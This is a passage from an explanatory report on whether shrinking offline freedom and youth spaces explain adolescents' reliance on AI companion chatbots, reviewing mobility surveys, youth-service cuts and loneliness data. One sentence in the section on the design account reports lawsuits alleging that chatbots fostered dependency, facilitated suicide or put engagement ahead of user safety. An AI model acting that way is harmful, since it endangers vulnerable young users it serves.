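# Whether shrinking offline social space drives adolescent reliance on AI companions

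## The claim, its links and the terms it uses

Adolescents in many countries are allowed to go to few places without an adult. Many of them talk to chatbots, computer programs that hold a conversation in ordinary language, for company, advice or romance. *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), from the nonprofit Common Sense Media, reports that 72% of 13- to 17-year-olds in the United States had tried this. Some writers on childhood and some youth workers argue that adolescents confide in chatbots because adults have closed off the places and times in which they could meet each other. Others blame the companies that build and sell the chatbots.

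If lost freedom is the main cause of adolescents' reliance on chatbots, youth clubs, safer streets and less anxious parents should reduce it, whatever the products are like. If the products are the main cause, an age limit or a redesign will help a lot and a new youth club will help little.

### Companion chatbots and general-purpose chatbots

A companion chatbot is one built or used for ongoing personal conversation, friendship, romance or role-play. The usual examples are Character.AI, Replika, Nomi and Chai. In its 2025 survey, Common Sense Media described them to teenagers as "digital friends or characters you can text or talk with whenever you want" (quoted in Michigan Public's *Most teens have used AI to flirt and chat*, 2025) and distinguished them from AI assistants, image generators and homework tools. General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, do many jobs, including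 answering questions, drafting essays and writing code.

Young people can also use general-purpose chatbots as companions, so the psychologists Kim, Xie and Yang (2025), in *I am here for you*, count ChatGPT or Claude as an AI companion whenever young people use it to talk about their day, share feelings or rehearse social situations. There is a good case for defining companions by use rather than by product label. When Common Sense Media surveyed 1,204 American children aged 9 to 17 for *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026), 40% named ChatGPT as the AI they used most, far more than named any other, and 37% of those who used any AI had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

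Teenagers also use AI companions for purposes other than companionship. In the 2025 survey, 46% reported using them as a general tool and only 9% as a friend, according to Brookings' *Should you have an AI companion?* (2025). A headline figure for "companion use" can therefore include a good deal of casual experimentation and miss adolescents who confide in a homework assistant.

Lawmakers have run into the same difficulty. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The definition excludes bots used only for customer service or technical help, video-game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that form no relationship with the user. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring warned in *California's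 Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens* that it might still cover website chatbots and virtual assistants with innocuous purposes.

For a causal claim about loneliness, defining AI companions by how adolescents use them works better, because a lonely adolescent doesn't need to download a special app. Adolescents often already have a general-purpose chatbot on their phones for schoolwork, and can easily go from asking it about an essay to asking it something personal.

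### Freedom, places and loneliness

Independent mobility is how far, and to which places, a young person may go without an adult. Mayer Hillman, in *One false move*, an early study of the subject, compared children's freedom to travel alone in the UK with that in Germany, and with that in the UK twenty years before. Shaw, Bicket and colleagues (2015), in *Children's Independent Mobility*, took the method to 16 countries and surveyed 18,303 children aged 7 to 15 between 2010 and 2012. They measured mobility chiefly by six permissions, asking whether a child may:

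- cross main roads alone
- go alone to places within walking distance, other than school
- travel home from school alone
- go out alone after dark
- take local buses alone
- cycle on main roads alone

These are permissions, so a child may hold all six and seldom use them. They also leave open whether there is anywhere worth going.

The American sociologist Ray Oldenburg (1932–2022) called home the first place in a person's life and work the second. A third place is somewhere beyond both where people gather regularly, voluntarily and informally. Project for Public Spaces' *Ray Oldenburg* (2025) dates the term to his 1989 book *The Great Good Place*, though Oldenburg and Brissett had already set out the idea in a 1982 journal article, *The third place*. His examples are mostly places for adults, such as bars, coffee shops, general stores and pool halls, but one of his lists includes youth recreation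 centres. In his account, a third place is on neutral ground and has regulars, and conversation is the main activity. He thought little of shopping malls, where he saw only a crowd of strangers.

For adolescents, it is more useful to define offline social space loosely, as anywhere other than home and school where people can meet informally, such as a park, café or youth club. This space can shrink because a place closes, as when a council shuts a youth club, or because parents forbid their children to walk there. Survey questions about permissions will detect only the second kind of loss.

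Loneliness is a feeling, distinct from being alone. The psychologist Peplau (1988), in *Loneliness*, defined it as the unpleasant experience that occurs when a person's relationships fall short in quality or quantity, and noted that people can be alone without being lonely, or lonely in a crowd. WHO's *Social connection linked to improved health and reduced risk of early death* (2025) similarly distinguishes loneliness, the painful gap between the connections a person wants and those they have, from social isolation, an objective lack of connections.

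Loneliness depends on what a person wants, so it can rise even when their social life stays the same. In Peplau's example, few ten-year-olds feel lonely over not having someone to date, but some teenagers with good families and good friends do, because they have come to think they should be dating.

Peplau also reported the sociologist Robert Weiss's distinction between social loneliness, the lack of a circle of friends and associates, and emotional loneliness, the lack of an intimate attachment. Closing a youth club seems most likely to cause the social kind, while a chatbot that plays the confidant or romantic partner seems to address the emotional kind. The two may often occur together in adolescence, but a chatbot does not necessarily fill the same gap that a lost meeting place leaves.

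Reliance is use that a person finds hard to stop, or that takes the place of people, sleep or schoolwork. Frequent use alone does not count. In Common Sense Media's 2026 survey, only 42% of the children who used AI every day said that a month without it would be very or somewhat hard. This figure is an imperfect measure of reliance on companions because the question covered all kinds of AI, and some of these children may have been thinking of AI they use for homework.

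### The claim as a chain

With these terms the claim that shrinking offline space drives reliance on companion chatbots comes out as a series of steps:

1. Adolescents have little independent mobility and few third places.
2. As a result they spend less time with friends.
3. Spending less time with friends makes them lonely.
4. Loneliness leads them to a companion chatbot.
5. For some of them, use of the chatbot becomes reliance.

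Psychologists call the move from loneliness to chatbots social compensation, in which people who lack good company offline look for it through technology. Kim and colleagues cite pooled studies of social media in which loneliness predicted more online social networking, so the idea predates chatbots and has some support.

Every step in a causal chain like this can be real while the overall effect is very small. Suppose that each of the four steps had a standardised effect of 0.3, meaning that a rise of one standard deviation in the cause produces a rise of 0.3 standard deviations in the effect. That is a respectable effect for an influence on individual behaviour. If the effects are linear and restriction affects reliance only through these steps, its total effect is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.008, which no ordinary survey could detect. The numbers are only an illustration, but because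 the effects multiply, evidence for one step (that lonely adolescents use chatbots more, say) is weak support for the whole claim. A defender of the claim might look for other routes from restriction to reliance. For example, an adolescent who is not allowed to go out might open a chatbot from boredom, without becoming lonely.

Three things complicate this causal chain. Phones may cut the time adolescents spend with friends even where parents allow them to roam and the youth club is open, which would give step 2 another cause. Product design affects step 5. Two equally lonely adolescents may rely on chatbots to different degrees because one chatbot is harder to put down. Reliance may also increase isolation. Time with a chatbot may replace time with people (displacement), and a person out of practice with friends may find them harder to approach. The chain would then be a loop, and a survey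 taken at a single point in time could not show where it began.

The most common evidence on this subject comes from surveys that measure everything once. These surveys can mislead when, for example, a third factor causes both of the things they link. Shyness might keep an adolescent at home and also make a chatbot more comfortable than a classmate. In that case, more freedom to go out would do little to reduce reliance on chatbots.

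Another possibility is reverse causation, where the supposed effect is really the cause. A 2026 Common Sense Media survey shows how hard it is to rule this out for chatbots. In the survey, 54% of daily AI users said they felt lonely at least some of the time, against 33% of those who used AI less than monthly or never. Common Sense Media says that lonely or unhappy teenagers may go to AI for support, or that too much reliance on AI may crowd out healthier ways of coping.

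The last is a possibility that people tend to overlook, rather than an error. Causes can interact, so that two together do more than the sum of what each does alone. Worn tyres on a dry road are a small danger, as are good tyres on a wet road, but worn tyres on a wet road are a large one. Stone, Burchfiel and Toscano (2026) report a similar pattern for phones in *Resilient Children, Struggling Parents*. In their American survey, teenagers with many hours of uncontrolled smartphone use had worse mental health, and the difference was greater where the parents were unhappy. If closed-off social lives and a compelling product interact in this way, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the harm each causes.

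### The restriction account and the design account

According to the restriction account, adolescents turn to companion chatbots mainly because offline social life has been closed to them. Its best-known advocates first made the argument about phones. In After Babel's *What Kids Told Us About How to Get Them Off Their Phones* (2025), Lenore Skenazy, Zach Rausch and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argue that the usual explanation, that smartphones addict children, leaves out a key part of the problem, which is that children need more freedom in the real world. Let Grow, an organisation that Haidt co-founded, makes the stronger claim that children go online because they cannot meet friends anywhere else without constant adult supervision. OnSide, a British youth-centre charity, extends the argument to AI, which it says becomes the most accessible option where youth services are few and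 mental health support is hard to get. *Loneliness in the Age of AI Companions*, a student project at OCAD University in Canada, also lists the decline of third places among the sources of the loneliness that chatbots may address.

The step from phones to chatbots is larger than it looks, however, because children who go online to meet friends are still in contact with other people, which a chatbot doesn't provide. The problem OnSide describes is also partly a shortage of counselling, which more freedom to roam would not fix.

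On the design account, the risk comes mainly from how companies build and sell companion products. Common Sense Media says that no one under 18 should use AI companions and has backed legislation to ban them for minors. Nina Vasan, founder of the mental health laboratory Stanford Brainstorm, says that "companies can build better" and that children should not use the products until there are stronger safeguards. Spark & Stitch Institute's *AI Companions Are Talking to Kids* quotes this view with approval. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits also allege that chatbots fostered dependency, facilitated suicide or put engagement ahead of safety, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

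Somebody who holds the design account can accept that adolescents are lonely, and even that lost freedom made them so. James Steyer, who founded Common Sense Media, introduced its 2025 survey by saying that children and teenagers had "never felt more alone". The disagreement is about what happens after a lonely adolescent opens the app, and whether a better product would leave that adolescent no worse off. Haidt draws on both accounts. Stone and colleagues quote his diagnosis of "overprotection in the real world and underprotection in the virtual world", the first half of which fits the lost-freedom account and the second the design account.

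Sellers also appeal to unmet need. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that the average American has fewer than three friends and has "demand for meaningfully more", about 15. He thought AI would probably not replace in-person connection, which he called better in many ways when people can have it, but said that people "just don't have as much connection as they want". This is nearly Peplau's definition of loneliness, presented as market demand. It doesn't explain why people lack friends, and the demand would be the same whether closed parks or Meta's own apps had caused it. Justin McLeod, the head of the dating app Hinge, objected that AI friends undermine real human connection and, according to Fortune (2025), compared them to fatty food.

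Zuckerberg's figure is also for Americans in general. The teenagers Stone and colleagues surveyed reported somewhat more close friends, an average of 3.1 at age 12 and 3.8 at age 17.

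## How much freedom and how many meeting places adolescents have lost

Adolescents can lose offline social space because rules about where they may go become stricter or because they have fewer places to meet. England has long records of both changes, which happened there at different times and affected different age groups.

### What English parents allowed, 1971 to 2010

In 1971 Mayer Hillman and a colleague surveyed 629 children aged 7 to 11 at English schools in Islington, Nottingham, Stevenage, Winchester and Oxfordshire. Hillman returned to the same schools in 1990 and added pupils aged 11 to 15, so there are no 1971 figures for the older group. In 2010 Shaw and colleagues repeated the survey with 481 primary and 546 secondary pupils, replacing three of the schools with others nearby. The figures below, from their 2013 report, are the percentages of children who had each permission.

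| May the child do this alone? | Ages 7–11, 1971 | Ages 7–11, 1990 | Ages 7–11, 2010 | Ages 11–15, 1990 | Ages 11–15, 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel home from school | 86 | 35 | 25 | 87 | 88 |
| Cross main roads (child's answer) | 72 | 51 | 55 | 97 | 99 |
| Use local buses (child's answer) | 48 | 15 | 12 | 84 | 87 |
| Go out after dark | not asked | 2 | 2 | 24 | 25 |

Younger children lost a great deal of freedom, mostly before 1990. The share allowed to travel home from school alone fell by 51 percentage points between 1971 and 1990, and by another 10 between 1990 and 2010. The share allowed to cross main roads rose slightly after 1990. Actual travel alone fell too, with primary pupils making at least twice as many unaccompanied weekend journeys in 1971 as in 1990 or 2010.

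The best-known evidence of lost freedom is about primary school children. Among 11- to 15-year-olds, freedom hardly changed between 1990 and 2010. This fits poorly with the idea that lost freedom drives reliance on AI companions, since it is mainly adolescents who confide in chatbots.

The survey does not rule out that English adolescents lost some freedom. Their freedom may have shrunk between 1971 and 1990, when the survey did not include the older group. Most of the questions are also too easy for teenagers. If 97% of a group can already cross main roads alone, the question can barely register a change. How late a 15-year-old can stay out matters more for their social life, and only about a quarter could go out alone after dark in either 1990 or 2010, so by this measure English adolescents had little evening freedom in 1990 and had not lost any by 2010.

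The data on trips to places other than school are less clear. In 1990, 84% of secondary pupils could make such trips alone. The 2010 figure was 42% counting only parents who said their child usually went alone, and 83% including those who said it varied. Researchers had changed the question's wording in between, so the difference may be real or may come from the new answer options. The share of secondary pupils who went to school with an adult did rise, from 9% to 17%.

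The samples were small and the schools were not randomly selected, so the percentages do not describe the whole country. Only 36% of the secondary pupils' parents returned the questionnaire in 2010. That year, 87% of the secondary pupils said they could use local buses alone, but only 59% of the parents who replied said their children could. Some children may have boasted, and some parents may have wanted to look careful. Either way, a survey of parents alone would have made English adolescents look much more confined than a survey of adolescents.

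Fear of traffic was the main reason parents gave for collecting their children from school. But parents worried less about traffic accidents in 2010 than in 1990, and over the same period the share of primary pupils who went to school with an adult rose from 64% to 77%. Some parents also collected their children to spend time with them or to meet other people. Safer roads might therefore restore less freedom than the parents' explanations suggest.

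### Where freedom fell elsewhere, and where it held up

German children had far more freedom than English ones. In 2010, 76% of German 7- to 11-year-olds could travel home from school alone, down from 91% in 1990 but still three times the English share. German secondary pupils kept most of their permissions, and virtually all could travel home alone in both years. But the share who could go out alone after dark fell from 37% to 24%, the clearest measured loss among adolescents in these surveys.

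In the 16-country comparison, carried out between 2010 and 2012, Shaw and colleagues ranked the countries on the six permissions, giving each age and each permission equal weight. Finland came first by a wide margin, followed by Germany, Norway, Sweden, Japan and Denmark. England came seventh, well behind those six, and South Africa came last. At age 8, most Finnish children could cross main roads, come home from school and go out after dark alone. In some of the other countries, most children could not come home from school alone until they were 12 or 13.

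By 15, most adolescents in nearly every country had every permission except going out alone after dark. Finland, Sweden, Japan and Denmark were the only countries where a majority at any age could do that. Adolescents in most of these countries therefore had a fair amount of freedom during the day but little in the evening, when school is over and friends are free. A ranking from a single period cannot show whether earlier generations had more evening freedom.

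Sweden is one of the few countries besides England and Germany where researchers have repeated a survey of children's independent travel. Between 1981 and 2012, the share of Swedish 7- to 9-year-olds who could walk to school without an adult fell from 94% to 46%. For visits to friends it fell from 98% to 67%, and for trips to the shops from 82% to 24%. The whole drop came before a 2009 round of the survey, and the figures then mostly held steady or rose slightly until 2012. Shaw and colleagues also cite an analysis of travel data from 1965 onwards in Denmark, Finland, Norway and the UK, which found less independent travel and more car use in all four.

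For most other countries, the evidence of decline comes from surveys that rely on parents' memories. They asked parents at what age they had been free to go about alone, and compared the answers with what their children could do. By this measure, children in Australia, Brazil, Finland, Ireland and Italy gained their freedom later than their parents had. In Japan little had changed, and in Israel children gained it earlier, in both Arab and Jewish communities.

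Parents' memories are an unreliable measure of how much freedom children have lost. A 40-year-old parent may misremember whether they first crossed a main road alone at seven or at nine, and may remember childhood as freer than it was. But nostalgia alone should have produced the same pattern in Israel and Japan, where it did not appear. The recollections probably get the direction of change right in at least some countries, but they are too rough to show its size.

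Girls and boys differ less in how much freedom they have than one might expect. In 1990, English primary school boys were more likely than girls to have each permission, but by 2010 the gap had nearly closed. Shaw and colleagues found no significant difference between 11-year-old girls and boys on any question in nine of the 16 countries. The main exception was Italy, where 71% of 11-year-old boys could walk to nearby places alone, compared with 46% of girls.

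### What American parents allow now

*High Tech, Low Play* (Toscano, Bailey and Stone, 2026) analyses a survey that the Institute for Family Studies, a research organisation, ran in the United States in late 2025. Almost 24,000 parents answered questions about more than 40,000 children, and 2,600 teenagers answered for themselves. Stone, Burchfiel and Toscano used the same survey for their findings on smartphones and mental health.

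According to these answers, most American 14-year-olds are not allowed beyond their own street without an adult, and about 60% of 17-year-olds are not allowed beyond their neighbourhood. Since the limits loosen with age, 11-year-olds are presumably more confined than 14-year-olds. Time outdoors without an adult is also short, rising from about half an hour a week at age 5 to 2.4 hours at age 17. The 17-year-olds' parents allowed them almost 20 hours a week on internet-connected devices, though this total counts an hour twice if a teenager used two devices at once.

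These limits are so much tighter than the English and German ones that the survey may not have measured the same thing. Parents supplied most of the answers, and in the English surveys parents reported less freedom than their children did. Toscano and colleagues partly corrected for this by using the teenager's answer when it gave a longer distance than the parent's, but they could do so only for the 2,600 teenagers who took part.

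The captions also leave it unclear whether the limit applies only to walking. One describes it as how far a child may walk, but in the web version Toscano and colleagues label the same chart as how far a child may "walk, bike or drive". The difference matters most at 17, when many Americans can drive. A parent who thought only of walking might answer "the neighbourhood" for a son who drives across town to see friends. The 2.4 hours cover only outdoor play and activities, so an afternoon in a friend's bedroom or a café would not count.

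Toscano and colleagues acknowledge that the exact percentages may reflect sampling errors, odd answers or children with disabilities. They still think it is hard to avoid the conclusion that a very large share of American teenagers have little autonomy. The exact share could be well off, but their conclusion seems right, because many parents would have to have misread the question for the true proportion of confined 14-year-olds to be small.

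The survey has no earlier round to compare with, so it cannot show that American teenagers have lost freedom. It does suggest that parents are not eager to grant more freedom. In the survey, 62% of parents said that 8- to 12-year-olds in general should have more supervision than they do now. Parents with graduate degrees were about 10 percentage points less likely to say so.

The Institute for Family Studies ran the survey with the Anxious Generation Movement, a campaign that is named after Jonathan Haidt's book and wants children to have more independence and fewer phones. The campaign's views are a reason for care with the stronger conclusions that Toscano and colleagues draw, though they do not make parents' answers false. For example, Toscano and colleagues claim that parental permission is the key factor in whether adolescents have rich social lives, but they infer this from answers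 that people gave at one point in time.

The researchers checked whether parents' rules about roaming were related to the places nearby. For the roughly half of respondents whose location they could identify, they looked at an official walkability score and measures of parks, woodland, building density and population density. None of these correlated with how far children could go or how long they spent outside.

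If that is right, building parks will do little for American adolescents unless parents also change their minds. But the test was limited because it used a single walkability score for each ZIP code, which may contain both quiet streets and busy roads, and the survey did not ask about crime. In the international comparison, several measures of road danger were associated with less freedom across countries. Both findings could be true, because a pleasant street makes no difference where the custom is to keep children close to home.

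Custom can strongly influence how much freedom parents give their children. Shaw and colleagues cite a 2013 British survey for the charity Play England in which 28% of parents feared that neighbours would judge them if their children played outside unsupervised. A new crossing or a lower speed limit would not remove that fear.

### What has happened to the places

England has unusually good records of public spending on places for young people because councils must report it. YMCA's *State of Play* (2026) puts English councils' spending on youth services at £419 million in 2024–25, 76% less than in 2010–11 after inflation, a loss of £1.3 billion a year. YMCA, a charity that runs 237 youth clubs a week in England and Wales, has an interest in higher funding, but *Youth Matters* (2025), from the UK's culture department, gives a similar fall of 73% between 2010–11 and 2022–23.

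Youth services also lost staff and buildings. England had 34% fewer full-time-equivalent youth workers in 2023–24 than in 2012–13, and the number stayed at 1,686 the following year. Using freedom of information requests, the public service union UNISON found that councils in England and Wales closed 1,243 youth centres between 2010 and 2023, more than two thirds of the total, and that 42% of councils no longer ran any (*Closure of more than a thousand youth centres could have lasting impact*, 2024). YMCA reports that the number of council-run centres in England then fell by another 12% in a single year. In London, 30% of youth clubs closed between 2010 and 2019, according to the economist Villa's study of how the closures affected schooling and crime.

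The 76% fall in spending does not measure the loss of places to meet, because the budget also pays for work with particular groups, such as drug treatment, youth justice teams and advice for pregnant teenagers. Councils are also not the only providers. Only 8% of English councils told YMCA that their area had no youth centre, so charities and others evidently run centres in many places where the council has stopped. It is unclear how many they run, since 32% of the councils that had assessed local needs did not know how many centres other organisations had in their area.

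Most adolescents did not go to youth clubs either. DCMS reports that only about one in ten people aged 10 to 19 in England had been to a youth club or centre in the previous year, while about half had taken part in a sports club or fitness class. Attendance might be higher if there were more clubs. Even so, losing a club probably changes little in a typical teenager's week and affects a minority most. A young person from Hastings told the government's researchers that for quite a lot of people the local club, now closed, "was the only thing they would do".

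The cuts were also uneven. Spending in Wales fell by 29% in real terms after 2010–11, far less than in England, and Welsh councils now spend £97 a year on youth services per 5- to 17-year-old, compared with £46 in England. Within England, more deprived areas lost more money per person than less deprived ones, so a national average understates the loss in poorer areas.

Losing local places can also make parents stricter about where children go alone. Shaw and colleagues point out that as families came to depend on cars, many neighbourhoods lost their local facilities. The nearest swimming pool or shop was then farther away, and parents were less willing to let a child make the longer journey alone. Young people in small towns told DCMS that buses were sometimes expensive or did not run, and some young women considered them unsafe. A 14-year-old with no lift may therefore be unable to reach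 a sports hall 30 minutes away by car.

Owners and local authorities can close a place to adolescents while keeping it open to everyone else. Some American shopping malls admit under-18s at certain hours only with an adult, and some cities set night-time curfews for minors. These restrictions can keep adolescents out even when their parents would let them go. Toscano and colleagues report what parents permit, so their figures do not include them.

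Adolescents' own views are less bleak than the spending figures. For OnSide's *Generation Isolation* (2026), the polling company YouGov surveyed 3,944 people aged 11 to 18 in England. It found that 21% did not feel they had a safe physical space outside home and school where they belonged, and 22% felt they had too little freedom and independence outside school. Both are sizeable minorities. OnSide runs youth centres and uses the first figure to argue for them. DCMS found more discontent when it asked a broader question, with only 45% of 10- to 19-year-olds agreeing that there were enough clubs and activities in their area.

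Adolescents who are allowed to go to few places may be content with that and not lonely. The 22% who want more freedom may therefore be a better guide to who is at risk than a count of those who have little.

OnSide's figures do not show a trend, because its surveys asked different questions. In an earlier round, which YouthLink Scotland's *Generation Isolation* summarises, 11% said they spent so much time on their smartphones because there was nowhere safe to hang out. The later figure of 21% came from a question about belonging, so it does not show that the problem has doubled. In the earlier survey, 20% said they had nothing else to do, and 43% of those who spent most of their free time on their phones did so because they worried about being left out by friends. A shortage of places was one reason among several, and not the most common.

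### When the losses happened

The largest measured loss of freedom was among English primary school children between 1971 and 1990, before Apple released the first iPhone in 2007 and OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Swedish decline came between 1981 and 2009, but its exact timing within those years is unknown. The English school surveys stop in 2010, so they do not show whether parents tightened their rules as smartphones spread among teenagers.

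The limited evidence on ordinary mobile phones does not link owning one to tighter rules. In the 16-country comparison, 11-year-olds with a phone had about as much freedom as those without one in most countries. Four countries showed a difference, and phone owners had more freedom in all of them except France. Parents may be more willing to let a child go out if the child can call home.

The cuts to English youth services came later and overlapped with the spread of smartphones. The Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, reports in *Core indicator* that spending in England and Wales in 2024–25 was 44% lower in real terms than ten years earlier, but only 0.3% lower than in 2019–20. Combined with YMCA's figure, this implies that more than half of the 2010–11 budget had gone by 2014–15, although the two series differ slightly in coverage. Spending rose slightly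 after the pandemic and has since fallen back. Most of the cuts therefore came several years before companion chatbots became common.

Neither loss coincides with adolescents' turn to chatbots, so neither can explain its timing. The arrival of the products explains it much better. The restriction account could still be right, because adolescents may have lacked company for decades and turned to chatbots once they became available. But the trends alone cannot support that account. A more useful comparison is between adolescents who have more freedom and those who have less, at a time when all of them can use the same chatbots.

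"Loss" is also a slightly misleading word for today's adolescents. An English 15-year-old in 2026 was born around 2011, when the youth budget was already falling, and has parents who may have been accompanied to school by an adult. This adolescent has less freedom and fewer clubs than people of the same age once had, but did not personally lose them, so any effect on loneliness would have to come from growing up with less of both.

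## Whether lost freedom explains less time with friends and more loneliness

Shrinking freedom can lead adolescents to chatbots through loneliness only if it reduces their time with friends and that reduction makes them lonelier. American adolescents see their friends much less than earlier generations did, and in nearly every rich country more 15-year-olds felt lonely at school in 2018 than in 2012. But American teenagers had already been seeing less of each other for years while they were becoming less lonely.

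### The fall in time with friends

Pandey (2026), in *Americans of all ages are spending less time socializing*, reports that 15- to 24-year-olds socialise for 35 minutes a day, down from an hour 20 years ago, a loss of nearly three hours a week. The figures come from the latest American Time Use Survey, which asks people to account for the previous day in a detailed diary. The average for all ages fell too, from 45 minutes to 35. Parents' rules don't restrict older adults, so part of the decline must have causes that affect all ages. Most 15- to 24-year-olds are also adults, few of whom need a parent's permission to go out.

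Among 15- to 19-year-olds, the same diaries show time with friends falling for 20 years and then jumping in 2025. Sean Geraghty and Mike Goldstein, who plot the series in Education Next's *Five Friendly Bets on Teen Life in 2036*, don't trust the jump. Only 188 teenagers supplied the 2025 figure, because a federal government shutdown cut the sample. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also used diaries from 12 November to 30 December to represent the whole last quarter, and schools are on holiday for much of that time. Geraghty and Goldstein expect the figure to drop back to about 50 minutes a day in 2026. Pandey's 35 minutes comes from the same year's data, so it deserves some caution.

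School surveys also show teenagers seeing friends and going out less. The Hill's *Teens are spending less time than ever with friends* reports that 44% of high school seniors saw friends in person almost every day in 2010, compared with 32% in 2022, according to Monitoring the Future, a national survey of American students. The typical eighth grader went out about two and a half times a week in 2000 and one and a half times in 2021. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from during the pandemic or soon after it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found that the share of waking time teenage girls spent alone rose from 33% in 2017–2019 to 42% during the pandemic, while boys' share rose from 40% to 58%.

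The decline began long before the pandemic, though. In *Less in-person social interaction with peers among U.S. adolescents* (2019), the psychologist Jean Twenge and two colleagues combined surveys of 8.2 million American adolescents and new college students from 1976 to 2017. College-bound seniors in 2016 spent an hour less a day with other young people in person than those in the late 1980s. They also did less paid work and spent about the same time on homework and organised activities, so they hadn't become busier.

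Most American teenagers still visit friends weekly, but the share fell from 88% in the 1980s to 69% in 2024, according to an Institute for Family Studies analysis cited by HomeWord, a parenting organisation.

### The rise in loneliness

The widest international record comes from PISA, a test of 15-year-olds that also asks about life at school. It is run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. *Worldwide increases in adolescent loneliness* (Twenge, Haidt, Blake and colleagues, 2021) uses answers from just over a million students in 37 countries between 2000 and 2018. School loneliness rose between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of the countries, more among girls than boys. Nearly twice as many students had high loneliness scores in 2018 as in 2012.

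Their measure overstates how many students were lonely. In The Shores of Academia's *The Perils of Improper Terminology* (2021), a blogger objected that only one of its six questions is about loneliness. The others ask, for example, whether students feel awkward at school or make friends easily. The cut-off for "high" loneliness was also so low that a student could pass it by giving mildly unhappy answers to two of the six. The blogger compared the resulting figures for 2018 with answers to the one direct question:

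| Country | "High" school loneliness (%) | Agreed they felt lonely at school (%) | Strongly agreed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37 | 24 | 7 |
| Australia | 34 | 20 | 6 |
| United Kingdom | 33 | 16 | 5 |
| France | 31 | 12 | 4 |

In France, most of the students classified as very lonely had denied being lonely at all. But loneliness still rose when measured by the direct question alone. The average share of lonely students in OECD countries went from about 9% in 2012 to about 16% in 2018, and the American share doubled from 12% to 24%. The Shores of Academia's *Student Loneliness Data from PISA Surveys 2012 and 2018 (OECD)* shows the share rising by at least a tenth in all 37 OECD countries with data.

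PISA's move from paper to computers may have inflated the rise in loneliness it recorded, because students may admit loneliness more readily on a computer. Its questionnaires were on paper until 2012, and computers became the main format by 2018, according to the OECD's *PISA 2022 Technical Report*. The change in format can't explain all of the rise, because Monitoring the Future also recorded one. In an essay that the World Economic Forum (2019) republished, Twenge reports that 39% of American 12th graders often felt lonely in 2017, up from 26% in 2012.

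Trends before 2012 fit poorly with the idea that seeing less of friends makes adolescents lonely. *Loneliness Among American Teens Declining*, a 2014 announcement from the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, describes a study by Clark, Loxton and Tobin that used Monitoring the Future data from 1991 to 2012. Over that period, students became less likely to feel left out or in need of more friends, although they had fewer friends to turn to.

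School loneliness has since eased. OECD's *Student attitudes towards learning* reports that in PISA 2025, 87% of students across OECD countries said they did not feel lonely at school, and that this share had risen since 2022 in 48 countries and regions. The remaining 13% would put school loneliness between its 2012 and 2018 levels, though each average covers a slightly different set of countries.

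In September 2026, the think tank IPPR reported in *Young people five times more likely to have no friends* that one in 20 young people in England had no close friends, up from one in 100 in 2014. The share of 16- to 21-year-olds with at least three close friends also fell, and fewer 14- and 15-year-olds were happy with their friends. IPPR blames a combination of austerity, the pandemic, social media and economic insecurity, and its associate director Avnee Morjaria mentions lost places and services. Youth club cuts don't match the timing well, because councils had made most of them by about the time the data begin. They match it better if closures harm people slowly, by leaving them without anywhere to make friends as they grow up.

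The World Health Organization's 2025 report covers the whole world but does not show how loneliness has changed over time. Between 2014 and 2023, 20.9% of 13- to 17-year-olds felt lonely, the highest share of any age group, compared with 11.8% of people aged 60 and over, according to The Star's *The global state of loneliness* (2025). In WHO's *From loneliness to social connection* (2025), loneliness affects about 24% of people in low-income countries and 11% in richer ones, perhaps because poverty limits the time and places people have for meeting. This gives some support to a broad version of the restriction account, in which poverty, as well as parents, limits social life. An expert interviewed about the report told Education Week (2025) that there isn't enough research on why young people are so lonely.

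### Little company does not always mean loneliness

The WHO figures suggest that groups with less company are not always lonelier. Older people are the least lonely age group, yet WHO estimates that social isolation affects up to one in three of them, compared with one in four adolescents. Similarly, American boys spent more of their time alone than girls did even before the pandemic, but worldwide, 24.3% of adolescent girls feel lonely, compared with 17.2% of boys.

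The OECD's *Social Connections and Loneliness in OECD Countries* reports a correlation of −0.02 between seeing friends every day and feeling lonely most or all of the time, based on a 2022 survey of the general population in 23 European countries. A correlation of 0 would mean the two are unrelated, and −1 would mean that one perfectly excludes the other. The result is weaker evidence against the restriction account than it looks, because correlations between two uncommon yes-or-no answers can't get far below zero. If 6% of people were lonely and 12% saw friends daily, the correlation would be only about −0.09 even if nobody who saw friends daily was ever lonely. The survey also covered adults, who may manage with less company than a 14-year-old. The result still suggests that extra contact protects people only a little.

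English evidence on boys and young men is similar. The UK government's *Loneliness, isolation and social connection among boys and young men in England* found that those with fewer close friends were more likely to feel lonely or isolated, but the link weakened once researchers accounted for mental health and bullying. Bullying may make a boy both lose friends and feel lonely, and more freedom from his parents would not help much with either. Young men who belonged to clubs and other groups were less lonely, which fits the case for youth clubs, though sociable people are also more likely to join one.

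Some adolescents may not much miss spending time with friends. In a July 2026 survey of American teenagers aged 13 to 17, the Survey Center on American Life (2026) found that a substantial number did not regularly spend time with friends, but that many teenagers were still satisfied with their lives.

### Adolescents with more freedom and with less

The best direct evidence that freedom leads to more time with friends comes from the Institute for Family Studies survey. American children spend more unsupervised time with friends as they get older, and Toscano and colleagues found that mobility limits "mediate" this entire effect of age. Among children whose parents let them go equally far from home, older children had no more unsupervised time with friends than younger ones. This suggests that teenagers see more of their friends because their parents let them go further, and that a 16-year-old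 who may not leave the yard spends about as much unsupervised time with friends as a young child.

Adolescents aged 14 to 17 who could go anywhere in their neighbourhood or beyond spent about four to five hours a week with friends outside school and organised activities, about as long as younger children with the same freedom. The figure for confined teenagers is less clear. Toscano and colleagues write that 14- to 17-year-olds who may not leave the home or yard have "barely more" time with friends than equally confined 5- to 9-year-olds, but then that the difference is "only about 2 to 3 hours". That difference is not small when the freest teenagers have four or five hours in all, so the researchers may have meant that the confined groups' total was two to three hours. On either reading, confined teenagers had at least two hours a week, so the freest had at most about three hours more.

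From this, Toscano and colleagues conclude that parents who withhold freedom inadvertently "trap" their children in the social lives of much younger ones. But, as with any survey taken only once, several other things could produce the same pattern:

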